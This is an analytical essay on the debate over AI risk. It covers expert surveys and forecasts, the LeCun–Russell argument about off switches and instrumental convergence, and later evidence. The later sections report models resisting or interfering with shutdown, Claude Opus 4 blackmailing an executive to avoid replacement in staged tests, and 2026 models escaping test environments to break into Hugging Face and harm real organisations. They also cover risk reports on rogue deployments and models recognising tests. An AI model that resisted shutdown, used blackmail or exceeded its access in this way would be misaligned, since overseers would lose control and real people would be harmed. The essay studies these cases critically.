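While Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over how suddenly superintelligence would arrive, most AI researchers thought it too distant to be worth discussing. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the subject harder to avoid after 2014 because famous people took it up, and by spring 2015 Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had voiced concern. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) objected that none of them was an AI researcher, and collected the opinions of people who were. It began with Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the public's fear came from confusing intelligence with autonomy.

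Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known statement of the timing doubt in 2015, when he said that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, reports that in December, at the leading machine learning conference NIPS, Ng compared fears about human-level AI to worries about travel to Alpha Centauri. Ng and Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, both thought the field might first stall and go through another "AI winter", a long slump like those that had followed earlier booms.

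Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, replied that people should prepare before they need the answers. Ng was glad that others were studying the ethics of AI, but he didn't want to spend his own time on it, and he thought unemployment was the bigger challenge. According to Conn, the panel disagreed more about when to start work on safety than about whether to do it.

The Mars comparison implies that the problem is remote and that nobody can usefully work on it yet. Nobody in 2015 knew what advanced AI would look like, and much of the safety research at the time assumed designs quite unlike today's language models. But some of the early work proved useful. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgments about which of two behaviours was better, and companies later used it to turn language models into helpful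 chatbots.

### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni thought Bostrom had relied on the wrong experts. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) put a single question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, a title it gives for long and significant contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows replied:

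| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and the headline on his article said that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

Etzioni hadn't asked the Fellows whether they were worried. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, pointed this out that autumn in a reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell was one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was very worried. The reply added that Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.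 Bostrom suspected that researchers gave too little weight to the chance of superintelligence arriving late, and his argument didn't depend on it arriving soon.

Bostrom had in fact asked researchers about the danger when he and Müller surveyed the hundred most cited people in the field. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity, but only 29 answered, so this is weak evidence too.

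Dafoe and Russell also recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Fusion power is an example on the other side, since physicists have been expecting it since the 1950s. In response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He welcomed the agreement that people should judge claims about risk from data, and said of the rest that "time will tell".

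None of the Fellows expected superintelligence by March 2026, and it had not arrived by then. The six who chose 10 to 25 years will be right if it arrives by 2041. But Etzioni was wrong from the start to infer "not a threat" from "not within 25 years".

### Russell's catalogue

Russell later devoted a chapter of *Human Compatible* (2019) to the reasons AI researchers and others had given for not worrying. As Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* recounts, he put the ones he considered barely worth answering under the heading "Instantly Regrettable Remarks". One was the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world.

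Russell's article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, based on the chapter, gave more space to Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. Kelly had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell answered that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them.

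Russell was most surprised by a 2016 report from AI100, a long-term study of AI based at Stanford, which said that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. He compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He had never seen serious AI researchers say this in public, and he put it down to tribalism, since the report offered no argument. But some of the researchers may simply have believed it. A few months earlier, with nobody to impress, a quarter of Etzioni's Fellows had chosen "never" in an anonymous poll.

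Russell argued against Ng that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers saw an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on stopping it. Suppose that making superintelligence safe takes 20 years of work, and that someone gives superintelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 25 per cent chance within 30. Starting now leaves a 10 per cent chance of finishing too late, and waiting ten years raises that to 25 per cent. These risks hardly depend on the most likely arrival date, so someone could accept them and still think that superintelligence was probably a century away.

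Russell's asteroid comparison makes his case seem slightly stronger than it is, because astronomers would know when the asteroid was coming and roughly what to do about it. He had a better argument that Ng's analogy was false, since nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies were spending heavily to build more capable AI. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

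Other objections in the catalogue have little to do with dates. The psychologist Steven Pinker trusted the "culture of safety" in advanced societies to deal with any serious risk. Russell replied that such a culture consists of people who point out what could go wrong, which Pinker wanted them to stop doing. Etzioni and Mark Zuckerberg complained that warnings ignored benefits such as safer cars. But people can work on a technology's risks without rejecting its benefits, just as nuclear safety engineers are not considered opponents of electricity.

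In his 2021 catalogue of AI risk scepticism, which is longer than Russell's, Yampolskiy treats "too far off" as an objection about priorities, not a technical one. That seems right, because a timing doubt is partly a judgment about what else deserves attention. In a second survey in 2023, he and Vemir Ambartsoumean sorted the objections by the type of mistaken thinking behind them. Both surveys are useful as lists, but sorting objections by type of mistake doesn't show that they are mistaken.

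Despite their heated debate, sceptics and believers wanted much the same thing in practice. Russell ended his chapter with a joke from Slate Star Codex in which both sides say that a couple of bright people should probably start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research, differing only in the order in which they make the two points.

### What researchers said in surveys

Larger surveys soon made it unnecessary to argue over 80 replies. Grace has run one four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She and her colleagues write to people who have published at the main AI conferences. Dafoe helped with the first round, in which participants received random subsets of the questions, as AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains. The questions have barely changed since, so the results are fairly easy to compare:

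| Survey | Replies | Even chance that machines do every task better | Even chance that machines can do every job | Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

The questionnaire gives human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the expected date for machines that beat people at every task hardly moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys.

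The gap between the two columns of dates is a reason to be cautious about all of these numbers. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, since a job is made up of tasks. Yet in 2023 the researchers expected machines to be capable of every job 69 years later than every task. Asking about jobs instead of tasks therefore changed the answer about five times as much as the arrival of ChatGPT did.

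Wording affected the answers about extinction too. Grace's team got a median of 5 per cent when they asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent, but 10 per cent when they asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The second event is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. Across four wordings, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes this bad ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 per cent, according to DailyAI. We can safely conclude that a large minority of AI researchers thought the risk substantial, but not that experts "estimate" it at 5 per cent.

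The dates also depend on the analysts' choices. Each researcher gave only three points, such as a 10 per cent chance by one year and a 50 per cent chance by another. The analysts then have to fit a curve to each set of points and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps require several judgment calls.

Non-response may also have skewed the surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI who had been on the 2015 panel with Ng, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited in 2023. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the point of view of an "AI-doomer", he told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. About one in seven people replied. If others refused for Dietterich's reason, those who replied were more worried than the field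 as a whole. Something similar may have happened to Bostrom and Müller, who got replies from 64 per cent of the people at a conference on AGI but only 31 per cent of everyone they asked. The AGI enthusiasts also tended to expect human-level AI sooner.

### Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter

In 2023 several eminent people said publicly that they had been wrong about how soon advanced AI might arrive. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made much of modern AI possible, left Google that May so that he could talk freely about the dangers. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. Now he said 5 to 20, without much confidence. He pointed out that GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any person, although it had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain. Copies of a digital model can also pool what each has learned almost instantly, while people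 have to explain things to one another. Computer scientists had known for decades that programs can be copied, but now a program had learned enough for the copying to matter.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, wrote in 2024 that he and most other researchers had not expected anything as capable as ChatGPT for decades. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he conceded that language models still reasoned and planned worse than people. But DeepMind's AlphaGo could already plan better than people at Go, he argued, so the missing step might be to combine the two. Within months OpenAI released o1, a language model that had learned by trial and error to reason before answering, which is at least close to what he described. Bengio also argued that because laws and treaties take years or decades to set up, anyone who can't rule out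 AGI within that time has a reason to start on them now.

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind the most sharply. In June 2022 he published some of the nonsense that an earlier model, GPT-3, had produced for him and a colleague. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, it answered October 2016. A year later he said in an interview that he had expected machines with anything like human minds to take hundreds of years, and that his beliefs were collapsing. He described watching computers reach one supposedly unreachable goal after another, from chess and Go to translation and then conversation. He was also shaken that networks could do so much without the looping structure he had thought essential to a mind. He seemed to dread AI eclipsing humanity at least as much as AI killing it.

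LeCun had the same evidence and didn't change his mind, for reasons that have more to do with what drives machines and the limits of language models than with timing. Ng wasn't persuaded either, but his objection had changed. In 2015 he had said the problem was too remote to work on, whereas by 2023 he said he couldn't see how AI would cause extinction, an objection that would apply even if superintelligence were due next year.

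### Todd's scoring of forecasts

The survey dates are too far off to check, but people have also made many short-range predictions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of these predictions with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. What they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

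Todd also checked his own forecasts. In August 2025 he had predicted that the best model would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. This made him more bullish than most. Models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. On a benchmark of hard programming problems, he had forecast 23 per cent for the end of 2026, but the best model reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025. The median expert had forecast 14 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

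Todd blames part of his error on treating exponential growth as linear. Suppose a score starts at 2 per cent and doubles every six months. After two years it reaches 32 per cent. Someone who saw it rise two points in the first six months, and expected the same rise in each of the next three periods, would have predicted 10 per cent. Todd had also assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might fade, but it didn't.

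The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. When more than a thousand researchers answered the fourth round of Grace's survey in December 2024, their median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, less than two years later, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Other experts had been less pessimistic. On a panel in 2025, the most optimistic quarter gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30 per cent, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. Todd had put the chance at 7 per cent by the end of 2027.

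Some forecasters came close, though, and others overestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, against an actual 40.7. The group was fairly close on most other benchmarks and badly underestimated only one, a test of hacking skill. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project in which superintelligence arrives in 2027, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the real pace at about 65 per cent of the scenario's, and later at 75 per cent.

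The misses are also less independent than they look, because one trend that ran faster than expected could make forecasters wrong on several questions at once. And most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd's evidence shows that people underestimated how fast AI would improve at things that are easy to measure. It is weaker evidence that human-level AI is close, especially if Naam is right that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in everyday work.

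Experts still don't think AGI is very close. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median year of 2050 if that happens. Together, these imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The institute's definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mostly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. But the same panel had a poor record on shorter-term questions. Experts expected that by the end of the year the best model would manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success, but before the survey closed, METR had already reported a model that managed 3.1 hours.

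### Evidence, selection or permission?

More AI researchers now say publicly that they are worried. The evidence may have changed their minds, but different people may be speaking, or the same people may feel freer to say what they already thought.

The famous converts can't show how opinion as a whole has moved, because journalists seek out people who change their minds. It is better to ask the same people twice, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in mid-2025 and spring 2026. Its panel predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Selection can't explain the change, since these were the same people, and changing a forecast took no courage. The superforecasters, who by Todd's count had underestimated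 AI most, also moved most, as people should when the evidence goes against them. But both shifts were small, and 74 per cent of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

Christiano had worried openly for years about losing control of AI, but his view of the timing changed. In September 2026 he said that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

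Yet the surveys suggest that much of the worry predates the evidence. In 2016, six years before ChatGPT, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, while some of the field's best-known members were comparing such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The median was the same in 2022 and 2023. People like round numbers, so opinion may have shifted somewhat without changing the median.

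*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) recalls that AI researchers embarrassed themselves with grand predictions before the AI winters, so academics in particular avoided speculating about the future afterwards. It finds that they are still cautious but now need to speculate much less, because it has become hard to name a task that researchers are sure AI won't do soon. This new evidence made it more respectable to worry about AI, but funding and support from other researchers had begun to do so earlier. In 2015 Musk gave $10 million for safety research and hundreds of researchers signed an open letter. Conn thought that opinion in the field had changed within the year, although no AI system of that year came close to human abilities.

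Some of this reticence lasted into 2026. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but that he had heard the same people express fear. He was only one witness, but Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that his posts prompted several people at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI to raise the alarm too. There had been no new development in the technology that week.

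Evidence seems to have brought researchers' forecasts forward, and the worry became public so suddenly largely because it had become acceptable to voice it. Selection effects probably exaggerate both changes, though nobody has measured by how much. The nearer dates matter even to someone whose estimate of the danger hasn't changed, because a 5 per cent risk of disaster in 45 years calls for research, while the same risk within ten years may call for slowing development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. According to the joke Russell quoted, even believers in the risk didn't want that a decade earlier.

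The Fellows Etzioni surveyed may yet turn out to be right that superintelligence was more than 25 years away. But doubts about timing have failed as a reason to put off thinking about it. A distant date never justified waiting, and researchers who were wrong by decades about mathematics cannot promise that the date is distant.

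## The argument over the off switch: LeCun and Russell in 2019, and later evidence

LeCun doesn't fear superintelligence mainly because he thinks nobody will give machines the desire to take over, a reason that has little to do with when superintelligence might arrive. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, Russell and Bengio joined a debate in the comments that was mostly about control. A reader later preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

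### Horns and coffee

Zador and LeCun argued that intelligence is only a tool, like horns, and doesn't make an animal want to rule. People associate intelligence with dominance, they wrote, because humans descend from primates that used it to win status. The instinct to survive came from natural selection, which AI systems never went through. Even among intelligent animals, the urge to dominate seems linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Male elephants, for example, fight for rank, while females live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Zador and LeCun did worry about AI weapons and lost jobs, but they were sure that robots would "remain under our command".

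Russell answered with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Somebody nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables that person. If fetching the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a shutdown is 1 per cent, leaving the person alone has an expected value of 0.99 and pressing the button has a value of 1, so the robot presses it. It would do the same for any chance of shutdown above zero. The robot needs no fear of death to act this way, because being switched off would stop it from fetching the coffee.

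Zador questioned whether pressing the button was the robot's best solution. People might retaliate, and if pressing it brings a 5 per cent chance of failure, the robot has a better chance of success if it leaves them alone (99 per cent against 95). Russell replied that he had specified the robot's situation himself, to show that a robot can have reason to prevent shutdown without a built-in survival instinct. The example does show that, but Zador was right that it doesn't show how often real machines would face such a choice. However, the threat of retaliation protects people only while they can retaliate, which gets harder as machines get stronger. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

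### What the argument needs

The coffee robot is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to share sub-goals, which Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relied on. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom named it in 2012. The shared sub-goals include staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping one's present goals. Omohundro said only that such tendencies would appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

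A machine has this kind of reason to resist shutdown only under certain conditions:

- It chooses actions by predicting their consequences.
- Its goal is still unfinished when the shutdown would come.
- It can foresee the shutdown and has some way to prevent it.
- Preventing it sacrifices less, by the standard of the machine's own goal, than the shutdown would.
- Nothing in the goal makes the machine prefer to let people decide.

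LeCun denied that these would all be true at once. He noted that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He also said that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous, because developers trained each one in advance and it then did its task without regard to any objective. Both points were fair, but they depend on what people choose to build. Elliot Olds, a commenter on the thread, had given the example of an AI that never finishes its task because its goal is to make as much money as possible on the stock market. Companies now sell agents that work on long tasks by themselves.

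Alex Turner, an AI researcher who blogs as TurnTrout, complained that everyone in the thread should have been debating how *probable* it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that a machine learns to seek it. A toy calculation shows why the probability might be high. Suppose a machine can end up in any of ten states, one of which is "off", and its goal favours one of them at random. Nine times out of ten, the goal favours a state other than "off", so the machine has a reason to avoid the off switch. Developers don't pick goals at random, though, and training may not produce a machine that pursues any goal single-mindedly.

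### "Why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

LeCun's main reply was that engineers would add safeguards to the objective. If they missed something, they would correct it, as parents correct children and laws correct companies. He expected this to be much easier with machines, because people can change a machine's objective directly. If that failed, people could attack the machine physically or build a second machine designed only to neutralise the first. He thought the specialised machine would always win, given similar computing power.

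As an example of correction, LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell used the example to challenge LeCun's claim that people would have to be extremely stupid to give a very powerful machine the wrong objective, because Facebook had done so with a system connected to billions of people. LeCun found this unremarkable, since Facebook had noticed the bad effects and fixed them.

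The example supports both men, but Facebook's software couldn't resist the change. A machine that plans ahead has the same reason to resist a new objective as to resist shutdown, because either would keep it from achieving its current goal. Russell said elsewhere that people can't "just switch off" a superintelligence any more than they can beat the Go program AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares. LeCun's brakes therefore have to work before the machine is capable enough to defeat them, including in situations their designers didn't foresee.

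Bengio acted mostly as a mediator. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing a machine's values, while Russell was not. The difference matters because a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average. Bengio also worried that a single greedy or careless person could release a dangerous AI, and that as machines become more powerful, mistakes would do more damage and leave less time to react. He doubted that one learned system could simply supervise another, because in his experience learned judges tend to be biased.

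Near the end, LeCun listed points he thought he and Russell might agree on. Nobody can foresee every effect of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objective, must do so when bad effects appear, and should have an easy way to do part of this by training. This conceded a point to Russell, who had complained that standard AI methods assume a fixed and known objective. LeCun still thought there was little risk of accidentally building a machine that was both dangerous and impossible to correct. He wrote that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered that nobody had designed fossil-fuel companies to cause climate change.

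### The off-switch game

Russell's remedy was to make machines unsure of what people want. He had worked out the reasoning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two other colleagues in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In the paper, a robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

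Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average. If the robot instead defers to a person who knows whether the action is good and will block it if it is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, because the person has information it lacks. A robot that is certain the action is good expects 10 either way and gains nothing by deferring.

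People make mistakes, however. The last column below assumes that the person makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a fallible judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

At 90 per cent confidence the robot is indifferent, and above that it prefers to ignore the person. With these payoffs, the robot defers only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be wrong itself. That is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified. But if it is 99 per cent confident when it should be 60 per cent confident, it will act, expecting a payoff of 9.8, and get 2 on average, although deferring would have brought 5. The robot's uncertainty therefore helps protect people, but this protection can fail if the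 robot is overconfident. Developers would also have to build a machine that reasons this way, and today's language models don't make such explicit calculations.

### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 researchers began to report that real models resisted shutdown. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, of the nonprofit Palisade Research, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that a shutdown would come before they finished. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* reported that several leading models sometimes interfered with the shutdown, in one set-up as often as 97 per cent of the time, and that some did so even when instructed not to.

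Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority, finishing the problems or accepting the shutdown. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown came first, the models they tested stopped resisting. In later tests, Palisade also found that the wording mattered a great deal, though clearer wording didn't stop every model from resisting.

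The confusion explanation is a good argument against a survival instinct, but Russell never claimed that machines would have one. A model that blocks its shutdown so it can finish some arithmetic is behaving like his coffee robot. However, one clear sentence usually stopped this behavior, and such a simple safeguard supports LeCun's side of the argument.

A different doubt about the blackmail experiments by Lynch and colleagues is that the models may have been playing a part, because the researchers had written a story in which blackmail was nearly the only way for the model to avoid replacement. Yet Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, compared with about 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This difference counts against the doubt, although what a model writes about its beliefs is not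 always reliable.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised the whole field of research on AI scheming. They compared it to 1970s research that claimed to have taught language to apes, in which enthusiastic scientists relied on anecdotes and read human motives into what they saw. They asked for proper control conditions and clearer hypotheses. Their criticism applies more to claims that models scheme or want to survive than to the finding that models sometimes disobey.

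### The break-ins of July 2026

The following year, models did harm outside staged scenarios. OpenAI was testing two models' hacking abilities in an environment isolated from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026), the models had identified the company as a possible source of material for completing the test. A technical report from OpenAI calls their actions an unintended "byproduct" of trying to solve the test. It also describes earlier warning signs, including an outage that agents caused in early July.

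Anthropic searched its records and reported on 30 July that its models had committed three break-ins. It later found a fourth, from January. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In all four cases, the testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, ABC11 reports.

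That excuse is weaker for a test at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model's task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

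Anthropic first told Congress that the misconfiguration best explained its incidents, and that they were not a sign of "misaligned goals". It later walked this back, according to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a security failure and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

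The second fault is close to what Russell described. Nobody had given these models a drive to dominate, and they did damage while pursuing an ordinary goal. But there is no sign that they were trying to avoid shutdown, and people did stop them. LeCun could also point out that the testers had deliberately removed some safeguards. They had a sensible reason, which was to measure what the models could do, but their decision shows that careful people will sometimes run powerful systems without full safeguards. LeCun's idea of defensive machines also held up fairly well. Hugging Face said that it had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI, although this did not prevent the break-in.

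### Safe because of limited ability

Whether people can still control the models depends on what the models could do if they tried. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined this at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by assessing the models' means, motive and opportunity. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it robust against serious efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected this to change considerably within months.

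In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company based its assessment partly on the claims that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive faults that it had missed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behaviour in tests less informative.

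METR's reviewers agreed in October that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to alignment training or safeguards (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

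This kind of safety is less reassuring than the kind LeCun had in mind, because it shrinks as the models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk of catastrophe from the July models low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

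Zador and LeCun's original argument has failed, because a machine can do harm and resist shutdown without any built-in drive to dominate. Russell's argument still holds as a conditional claim about what a capable enough machine would have reason to do if it pursued a goal in a certain way, and some current models sometimes behave a little like that. LeCun's revised claim, that people will be able to correct such machines whenever something goes wrong, is still unsettled. People have been able to correct models so far, but those models could not yet stop them.

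## Doubts about the technology that persist: language models and "AI as Normal Technology"

LeCun had another reason for not fearing the AI of the 2020s. He thinks language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, will never reach human-level intelligence by themselves. Many researchers doubted the technology even while it was improving quickly. Some claimed that models couldn't do a certain task, which is disproved once a model does it. Others said that models don't understand what they write. As with Searle's Chinese room argument, no number of good answers will settle that. Others, including LeCun, thought the current method of building AI would stop short of human abilities, which is hard to test because developers keep changing the method.

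A failure that seems to support all of these doubts can instead result from how a product was built. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, Mitchell and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, discuss a case in which ChatGPT could not draw a room without an elephant, and then assured Mitchell that the picture contained none. Narayanan explained that the chatbot was separate from the image generator and couldn't see the picture. The false assurance came from the way OpenAI had connected the two programs, so it is poor evidence about what language models can understand.

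### Parrots and octopuses

The best-known claim that language models lack understanding comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Much of the paper is about the energy that large models use and the prejudices in their training text. Its technical claim is that a language model works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to learned probabilities, without any reference to meaning.

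Bender and Alexander Koller had given the reasoning a year earlier. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of the islanders. The other islander then writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fend it off with some sticks. The octopus has seen only the words, never a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller concluded that a system can't learn meaning from text alone.

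This failed as a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless replies, but later models give sensible ones. The claim about understanding is harder to refute, though there is some evidence against it. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on nothing but lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found that the network had learned to represent the position on the board internally, and when they altered that representation, its moves suited the altered position. Bender could reply that the network still has no idea what a board is. She may be right, but a system can lack understanding in her sense and still keep track of what its symbols describe.

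Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, still thinks that people "mistake more plausible and complex sentences for evidence of thought". As an artist who explores how AI goes wrong, he finds the machines fragile, and he fears that belief in AGI leads people to trust them where they shouldn't. His warning about fluent prose is sensible, but it doesn't apply to work that a computer can check.

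### Predictions of a wall

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, tried to explain why her field kept overestimating its progress. *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes four fallacies. Researchers assume that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. They expect tasks that are easy for people to be easy for machines. They use words such as "read" and "understand" for programs that do something much simpler. And they think intelligence happens in the brain, without the body.

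Mitchell's warning about easy and hard tasks has held up best, since AI can now prove famous theorems but can't reliably tidy a stranger's kitchen. Her warning about narrow tasks looks weaker, because training models to predict text turned out to be a step towards translation, programming and mathematics. But she was criticising people's reasons for optimism, and their optimism could be right even if those reasons were bad.

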